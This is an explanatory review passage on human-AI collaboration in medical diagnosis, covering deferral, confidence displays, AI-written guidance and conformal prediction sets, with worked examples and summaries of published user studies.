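The more basic objection is that the display misleads people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can, and say that their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. They suggest thinking of the altered figure as a nudge that helps people absorb what a probability means. But a doctor uses a probability for more than choosing the more likely diagnosis. She might start a risky treatment at 94% and order another test at 80%. And since the display alters the figure in the same way for everyone, a colleague who takes it literally will become overconfident.

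Telling users where the model does well and badly is a more honest way to correct their reliance on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of how a model performs on particular groups of cases, with 225 participants in three domains. The descriptions helped people correct the AI's failures and rely on it where it was more accurate. This approach seems better suited to deferral, because an expert with a deferred film needs to know how reliable the model is on similar films.

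### Guidance instead of an answer

If seeing the model's answer anchors the expert, the model could produce guidance instead. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) call this learning to guide in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*. They argue that under learning to defer, people may over-rely on the machine's decisions and get no help on the cases it defers. In learning to guide, the machine writes guidance for every case and the expert makes every decision. For a chest X-ray, the guidance might describe signs in the image that bear on the possible diagnoses.

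The model is trained to write informative text. In *Learning to Guide*, people score how informative the generated texts are, and these scores help tune a model that already captions images. In *Learning To Guide Human Decision Makers With Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further for models that handle both images and text.

The evidence for this approach is still thin. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini describe their results on a medical diagnosis task as preliminary. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026) adds conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping a chosen kind of error below a set rate, and reports better decisions in a simulated scenario. The best support from real users comes from Jain and colleagues, who found that quotations without a verdict helped fact-checkers, at least until they had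 more practice.

*Learning to Guide* claims that the method prevents automation bias because the expert makes all the decisions, but the model's text can still bias those decisions. A text that describes a shadow in the left lung and leaves out a fainter one in the right can lead a radiologist to miss the second, which is an error of omission. A sentence such as "dense area typical of infection" is close to a diagnosis. Scoring the text for informativeness also doesn't guarantee that it is true.

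### Whether the training will suit the next user

All these methods fit a model to people's behaviour at one time, but that behaviour changes. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each user as static. Most of Li and Steyvers's participants learned how far to trust an overconfident AI when they received immediate feedback.

Learning from feedback wouldn't necessarily undo the effect of a distorted display. If the distortion exactly cancels a user's tendency to discount the figures, her beliefs about the AI are already right on average, so feedback gives her no reason to revise them. But the same feedback would probably have taught her to stop discounting undistorted figures. Where people get no feedback, as in much of radiology, the effect could last longer, but nobody would notice if the distortion had stopped helping.

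People also get better at the task itself, as Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did. A model trained to compensate for a beginner's weak spots may then be tuned to cases she no longer finds hard, and less accurate than an ordinary model on everything else. Designers can retrain it if they keep collecting unaided decisions.

A model of behaviour fitted to one group may also be wrong for another. Lu and colleagues found that individuals adopt AI recommendations in distinct patterns, and a hospital normally has one AI model for many radiologists. But Vodrahalli and colleagues' display, tuned on Americans, also worked in Britain. In Mahmood and colleagues' simulations, training with the wrong assumption about people's thresholds still usually beat standard training. It failed when most people's thresholds were so high or so low that they took nearly all advice or nearly none. None of these studies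 involved experts.

Bhatt and colleagues learn a separate policy for each person, which avoids this problem, but these policies can only choose among existing kinds of help.

### How often a team beats its better member

Complementarity is rare in practice. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Amin and colleagues cite it among several studies as evidence that such teams "routinely underperform". Results from more recent experiments, and some older ones, are mixed but mostly point the same way:

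| Task | Person and AI together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients (Buçinca and colleagues) | 56–57% | 75% |
| Dog X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 90–91% | 94% |
| Written medical cases (Everett and colleagues) | 82–85% | 87% |
| Classifying images, simulated users (Amin and colleagues) | 75% | 83% |
| Classifying images, real users (Mahmood and colleagues) | 75% | 67–73% |
| Checking sentences, cases divided (Jain and colleagues) | 89.3% | 87.7% |

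These studies are not a systematic sample, and their tasks differ too much to average the results. In one of the two successes, the researchers had deliberately limited the AI's accuracy. In the other, the AI decided most sentences by itself, and people judged the rest without seeing its output. Wilder and colleagues also report human-AI teams that did better than either people or machines alone, again by dividing the cases between them.

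The switch-rate model helps explain why advice so seldom achieves this. On a yes-or-no task, an expert who switches equally often whether the model is right or wrong ends up with an accuracy between her own and the model's. To beat both, she has to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A system that instead divides the cases between the expert and the model needs an estimate of which is more likely to be right, and a designer can get that from data.

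A team of an expert and an AI may be worth having even if it performs worse than the AI alone. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, for example, did better with the AI's help than without it. Bansal and colleagues note that the law sometimes forbids full automation. In those cases, the useful comparison is between the team and the expert working alone.

The same comparison is needed on deferred cases, where the expert should already be better than the model. Neither Mahmood and colleagues nor Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their methods on cases chosen because the model was weaker than the person.

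## Showing a set of possible answers instead of one

A model can also give the expert several possible answers. Instead of "pneumonia", it might list "pneumonia or tumour" and leave the radiologist to work out which it is. Researchers call such a list a prediction set if they build it to contain the true answer with a chosen probability. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Researchers hope the radiologist will still benefit from having unlikely answers ruled out, but won't have a single answer to accept without thinking.

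### Building a set from held-out cases

The usual method is split conformal prediction, which works with any classifier. It needs some labeled cases that the classifier was not trained on.

Suppose that the shadow on every film is one of four things: pneumonia, a tumour, fluid or an old scar. A hospital wants 80% coverage and has ten held-out films (a real hospital would use far more). For each film, it takes the probability that the model gave to the true answer and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model did badly. In order, the ten scores are

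$$0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.55,\ 0.70,\ 0.90$$

The hospital then picks one of these scores as a threshold. With n held-out films and a permitted miss rate of α, it takes the score with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, and the ninth-smallest score is 0.70. For each new film, the set includes every answer that scores 0.70 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%:

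| New film | Pneumonia | Tumour | Fluid | Scar | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | Pneumonia |
| B | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia, tumour |
| C | 29% | 27% | 24% | 20% | Empty |

The set is larger for film B than for film A because the model is less confident about film B. For film C, the set is empty because no answer reaches 30%. An empty set can't include the true answer, so the system can let the radiologist choose from the full list instead.

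The method works because the new film is of the same kind as the other ten. If the hospital could score its true answer too, that score would be equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of being no higher than the ninth-smallest of the other ten scores, and whenever that happens, the true answer is in the set. The "+1" in the formula is needed because using the eighth-smallest score, 80% of the way up the ten, would give coverage of only 8 in 11 (73%). The coverage is right even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor model will produce larger sets.

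### Coverage holds only on average

The 82% coverage is an average over new films and over the possible choices of held-out films. A hospital that happens to pick ten easy films will set a threshold that is too strict. A hospital's actual coverage will typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points with ten held-out films, and by about one point with 1,000.

A second limitation, which more data doesn't remove, is that the coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. Sets with 90% coverage overall could include the correct answer for 98% of 900 ordinary films but only 18% of 100 difficult ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that applied papers sometimes call the guarantee "personalized", although it doesn't apply to any particular patient. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a chosen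 coverage for each individual case.

This matters for deferral because a system defers the films that are hard for the model. If the hospital chooses its threshold using all films but shows the sets only for deferred ones, true coverage on those could be far below the figure on the screen. If it has enough past deferred films with known answers, the hospital can use them to choose a separate threshold, which would give the right average coverage for deferred films as a group. The guarantee also no longer holds if new films stop resembling the held-out ones, for instance after the hospital buys a different scanner.

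### Choosing only from the set

A designer has to decide whether the expert may give an answer outside the set. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) require the expert to choose from the set. They reason that an expert who may go outside it has to judge when to do so, which is the same problem as judging when to trust a single prediction.

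If she must choose from the set, her accuracy is

$$P(\text{right})=P(y\in C)\times P(\text{right}\mid y\in C)$$

where C is the set and y the true answer. Lowering the coverage makes the first factor smaller, because more sets miss the true answer. It usually makes the second factor larger, because she has fewer wrong answers to choose from. These invented figures show the trade-off for a task with ten possible answers:

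| Coverage | Average answers in the set | Accuracy when the set contains the true answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 76% | 76% |
| 98% | 4 | 84% | 82% |
| 94% | 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 99% | 79% |

The best coverage here is 94%, though a statistician might have chosen 95% or 99% by convention. Straitouri and colleagues find it by trying every threshold the held-out cases allow and estimating the expert's accuracy at each.

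They make these estimates from the radiologist's unaided decisions. Suppose that when the shadow is a tumour, a radiologist working alone says tumour 60% of the time, pneumonia 25%, scar 10% and fluid 5%. If the set contains only tumour and pneumonia, they predict she will be right 71% of the time (0.60/(0.60 + 0.25)). If it contains only tumour and scar, they predict 86%. The calculation assumes that removing some answers doesn't change her relative preference between the others. This is a weaker form of the fixed-expert assumption, because the designer again predicts aided decisions from unaided ones.

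In simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, an expert and a classifier that were each right 70% of the time reached 87% together. On a dataset of small photographs with ten categories, people's recorded labels were right 94.7% of the time and the best classifier 96.4%, while the calculated accuracy with answer sets was 99.0%. No person used the system in either case. Straitouri and colleagues also simulated experts whose preferences changed with the answer set, and these experts still benefited, largely because many sets contained only the correct answer.

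The best sets were larger for more accurate experts, because an expert who is nearly always right gains little from a shorter list and loses more when it leaves out the true answer. If a set contains every answer, the expert decides alone, and if it contains only one, the model in effect decides. Straitouri and colleagues note that for some tasks the best system would show only these two kinds of set. Such a system would do exactly what a learning-to-defer system does when it hides its predictions.

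### Why the best sets are hard to find

Conformal prediction adds answers to a set from most to least likely, as ranked by the model, so a set can't include the second most likely answer without the first. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that this restriction can be a mistake.

Their example, put in medical terms, is a film with a 40% chance of showing pneumonia, 35% a tumour and 25% a scar. When the radiologist sees all three answers and it is pneumonia, she is equally likely to choose any of the three. When it is a tumour or a scar, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise says pneumonia. Her overall accuracy is 49%, and no set that conformal prediction can produce does better. But she never confuses tumours with scars, so if the set contains only those two, she is right whenever the answer is one of them, which is 60%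 of the time.

The best set leaves out pneumonia, the most likely diagnosis, because the radiologist is bad at recognising it and mistakes other conditions for it. But leaving it out means every patient with pneumonia gets the wrong diagnosis, and few hospitals would accept that in exchange for higher average accuracy.

With three possible answers, a computer can try every set. With 100 there are more than 10³⁰ sets, and De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard in general. This means that almost certainly no method can always find it in a reasonable time as the number of answers grows. Their proof relies on an older problem, in which each answer can be pictured as a dot, with a line between any two that the expert never confuses. If all the answers are equally likely, and she is bad enough at telling the other pairs apart, the best set is the largest group of dots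 that are all joined to each other. Finding that group is known to be hard. Even guaranteeing a set reasonably close to the best is hard.

They propose a shortcut that considers the model's top answer, then its top two, then its top three, and so on. From each group, it builds a set by repeatedly adding the answer that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy, and it keeps the best set it finds overall. By that estimate, the result is never worse than a conformal set, and in simulations it was nearly as good as the best possible set. But the estimate is still based on which answers the expert confuses when she works without the model's help. The sets also no longer have guaranteed coverage, and the one in the example above contains the true answer only 60% of the time.

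### Testing both interfaces on people

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested two ways of showing people a set of possible answers. One version of the task required people to choose from the set, while the other added an "Other" option that led to the remaining categories. The 2,751 participants, recruited from Prolific, gave about 194,000 answers as they sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. Participants were right 76.0% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

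People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, at every level of coverage worth considering. When the set contained the true answer, they also did better with smaller sets on all but the easiest photographs. Giacchetta and colleagues used sets of this kind to get the image results for their rule on when to show help.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the advantage of restricting people to the set by comparing two counts from the version with "Other". People gave a wrong answer when the set contained the true one more often than they gave the true answer when the set had missed it. This comparison overstates the benefit of the restriction, because many of those wrong answers may have come from inside the set, and the restriction wouldn't have prevented them. The higher accuracy doesn't depend on this explanation.

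Part of the advantage probably comes from automation. When the set had one answer, people in the strict version had to give it, so the classifier's answer was final, and on this task the classifier was almost 9 points more accurate than people. On deferred cases, the expert should be more accurate than the classifier, so forcing her to accept a one-answer set would replace her answer with one from the less accurate source.

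The study also tested a way to find the threshold that gives the best coverage, using people's actual responses to sets. It assumes that someone who picks the right answer from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it, and that someone who fails with a set containing the right answer would also have failed with a larger one. One response therefore shows what would have happened at many other thresholds. The method needs about seven responses to get one result for each of 120 thresholds, whereas testing them separately would take 120. Someone has to know the true answer each time, so a hospital would probably do this before deployment. People were more accurate with the thresholds found this way than with the one calculated from their unaided confusions.

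### Sets that people could ignore

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which people could give any answer they liked. The three tasks were naming objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia (as a politician or a sports team, for example). On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets. Both kinds of list had the same coverage, which participants could see on screen. All 450 participants were recruited through Prolific and were shown the correct answer after each response.

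People were more accurate with conformal sets than without help on all three tasks, and the differences were large. They were also more accurate than people who saw the top three answers, by a medium-sized margin. The researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance, but the results would also have been significant with the usual two-sided tests. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

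Since the conformal sets and the top-three lists were equally likely to contain the true answer, the advantage of conformal sets must come from their varying size. They averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and a short set also indicated that the model was confident. In a follow-up on the emotion task with 50 more people, the researchers increased the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77 answers while keeping the coverage the same. Accuracy was 56.9% with the larger sets, 59.1% with the smaller sets and 55.4% with the top three.

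These figures are still well below the model's accuracy on that task, 67.2%. The model alone also did better than people with sets on the Wikipedia task, so the object task was the only one where people and the model together did better than either alone.

Participants chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, very close to the stated coverage for each task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying set sizes may help people see when to trust a set. But a matching overall rate doesn't show that people rejected the set when it lacked the correct answer. On the emotion task, people chose from the set 92% of the time and were right 59% of the time, so wrong choices from the set made up at least 33% of all their answers and most of their mistakes.

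Neither experiment tested professionals. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors, and add that their own study cost £7,150 even with lay participants. Viewing a photograph for a fifth of a second is also very different from reading a film, which a radiologist can study for as long as she needs.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) had earlier compared showing people a set of possible answers with showing them a single prediction. They also tested a system that left some cases to the person so that it could show smaller sets on the rest. According to Cresswell and colleagues, the experimenters picked the images by hand, favouring ones where the single prediction was wrong or where deferral had made the sets smaller. That selection makes sets look better than they would in ordinary use, and it invalidates the coverage guarantee.

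### Whether sets reduce anchoring

A set with one answer is an ordinary prediction, and the method does nothing to make people less likely to accept it uncritically. Such sets are common. On the object task in Cresswell and colleagues' trial, sets averaged 1.68 answers, so at least about a third had only one, if none were empty. Conformal sets also improved accuracy most when they had a single answer. Much of the benefit in the trial may therefore have come from showing people the model's answer when the model was confident. The trial had no group that always saw a single prediction, so it can't show whether sets cause less anchoring than single answers do.

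On a yes-or-no question, there is even less difference, because the only possible sets are "pneumonia", "no pneumonia", both and neither. A system that shows these sets is showing its prediction when its confidence is high and withholding it otherwise, as in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with clinicians. Sets therefore offer something new only when a question has three or more possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, listing both answers may at least make clinicians less likely to read a missing prediction as a sign that the patient is healthy, which was one suggested reason for the missed treatments in that experiment.

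Answer sets suit deferred cases better in one respect, because the model is usually unsure about these cases. Their sets should therefore tend to have several answers, and the expert still has to weigh the evidence for each. But she can also anchor on the whole list and stop considering answers outside it, which would be an error of omission.

There is some evidence that sets do harm where the model is weak. When Cresswell and colleagues broke down their results by object, people with sets tended to be less accurate than people without help on several objects that the model recognised poorly, including bandages, batteries and buckets. The researchers had not planned this comparison and did not test it statistically. Still, the pattern is consistent with the camera-trap results, even though these people were free to ignore the sets.

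### When the set leaves out the true answer

Suppose a radiologist would have recognised a tumour on her own, but the model's set contains only pneumonia and scar. If she has to choose from the set, she will get the case wrong. Researchers call an error counterfactual harm when the expert would not have made it without the system.

Forcing experts to choose from the set also limits their accuracy to its coverage, which is the share of cases where the set contains the true answer. If coverage is only 80% on a group of deferred films, and a radiologist working alone gets 85% of the covered films and 70% of the others right, her unaided accuracy is 82%. With the sets, she would get only 80% right even if she always picked the true answer when it was available. A designer should therefore check that coverage on deferred cases is higher than the expert's unaided accuracy on them, because otherwise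 forced-choice sets can't help.

A later paper by Straitouri and colleagues, from 2024, studies the trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual harm, according to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which itself uses conformal prediction to defer cases to several experts. The assumption behind Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method gives one way to put a number on the harm. If a shorter list never spoils a right answer that is still on it, the only way a forced choice can do harm is by leaving that answer out. The rate of harm is then

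$$P\big(h_0(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ y\notin C(x)\big)$$

where h₀(x) is the unaided decision. A hospital can calculate this from old labels. Suppose it has 1,000 of them. At 95% coverage, the sets miss the true answer on 50 films, 20 of which the radiologists had read correctly, so the harm is 2%. At 90% coverage, they miss it on 100 films, 45 of which the radiologists had read correctly, so the harm is 4.5%. A hospital that will accept at most 3% has to choose the higher coverage, even if the lower one would give better accuracy overall.

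Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list. The finding that people do better with smaller sets supports it only on average, so it could still fail for a radiologist who would have said "tumour" on her own but changes her mind when she sees pneumonia listed as the only alternative. The true rate of harm would then be higher than the calculated rate.

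Letting the expert choose outside the set means she is no longer forced into an error when it omits the right answer, but she has to recognise that the set is wrong. Noorani and colleagues (2026) instead have the expert propose a set, which the AI then refines. If she proposes tumour and scar, the AI might add pneumonia or remove scar. A cautious designer would require much stronger evidence for removing an answer than for adding one, because removing the right answer does harm, while adding a wrong one only makes her choice a little harder.

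### What an expert should do with a set

Hullman and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the best way to use a prediction set is undefined. A reliable probability leads directly to a decision once the expert knows how bad each mistake would be, but a set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely.

In this invented example, the set contains pneumonia and tumour, and the doctor is deciding whether to order a CT scan as well as antibiotics:

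| | Cost if pneumonia | Cost if tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics alone | 0 | 50 |
| Antibiotics and a scan | 5 | 5 |

The scan is worthwhile if the chance of a tumour is above 10%. With high coverage, the same two-answer set could appear whether that chance is 2% or 40%, so the set isn't enough to decide whether to scan.

People might assign probabilities to the answers in a set in various ways, and Hullman and colleagues work out what several of them imply. One person ignores everything outside the set and treats the answers in it as equally likely. Another keeps her earlier beliefs about how common each answer is and rescales them to fit the coverage. If she thought tumours were twice as common as scars and sees a 95% set containing only those two, she will put the chances at about 63% and 32%, with 5% left for everything else. This reasoning is incorrect because the 95% is an average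 over all sets and may not hold for this one. A perfect reasoner would need to know how often each answer had turned out to be right when this exact set appeared.

The best set of answers to show depends on who will use it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One always picks the true answer if the set contains it, so her accuracy equals the coverage, and the other picks at random from the set. Suppose a designer can offer sets of four answers with 95% coverage or sets of two with 85%. The first user would be right 95% of the time with the longer sets and 85% with the shorter ones, while the second would be right about 24% and 43% of the time. Real experts fall between the two, and their position probably varies from case to case.

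In an image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which Hullman and colleagues discuss, some participants said they first decided on a label and then checked whether it was in the set. Others said they read the set first and used it to narrow down what they looked for. The first group were in effect deciding before seeing the prediction, so the risk of anchoring from the same display may differ between people.

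Kiyani and colleagues (2025), as Hullman and colleagues report, prove how someone should use a set if she knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit her losses in the worst case. She should look at the worst outcome of each action among the answers in the set, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, antibiotics alone could lead to a loss of 50, while adding the scan leads to a loss of at most 5, so she orders the scan.

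Hullman and colleagues accept that this caution may suit some medical decisions. But a doctor who followed it every time would order scans for many patients with a 2% chance of a tumour, and those scans would do more harm than good on average. The proof also assumes that she knows nothing about the patient beyond the set, whereas hospitals ask for her opinion because they believe she knows more.

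Showing a probability beside each answer would address part of the objection, but the probabilities that neural networks produce are often unreliable, and correcting them takes a lot of data when there are many possible answers. This is one reason researchers turned to sets. Hullman and colleagues also warn against finding the coverage at which people do best in one experiment and then using that level elsewhere, because the best level may change with the task, the stakes and the people.

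Clinicians in one interview study described two uses for prediction sets: ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and identifying patients who need to stay in hospital. Using sets to rule out a condition is safe only if they rarely omit it when the patient has it. Average coverage doesn't measure this. If 1% of patients have a disease, a system could omit it from every set and still reach 95% coverage overall.
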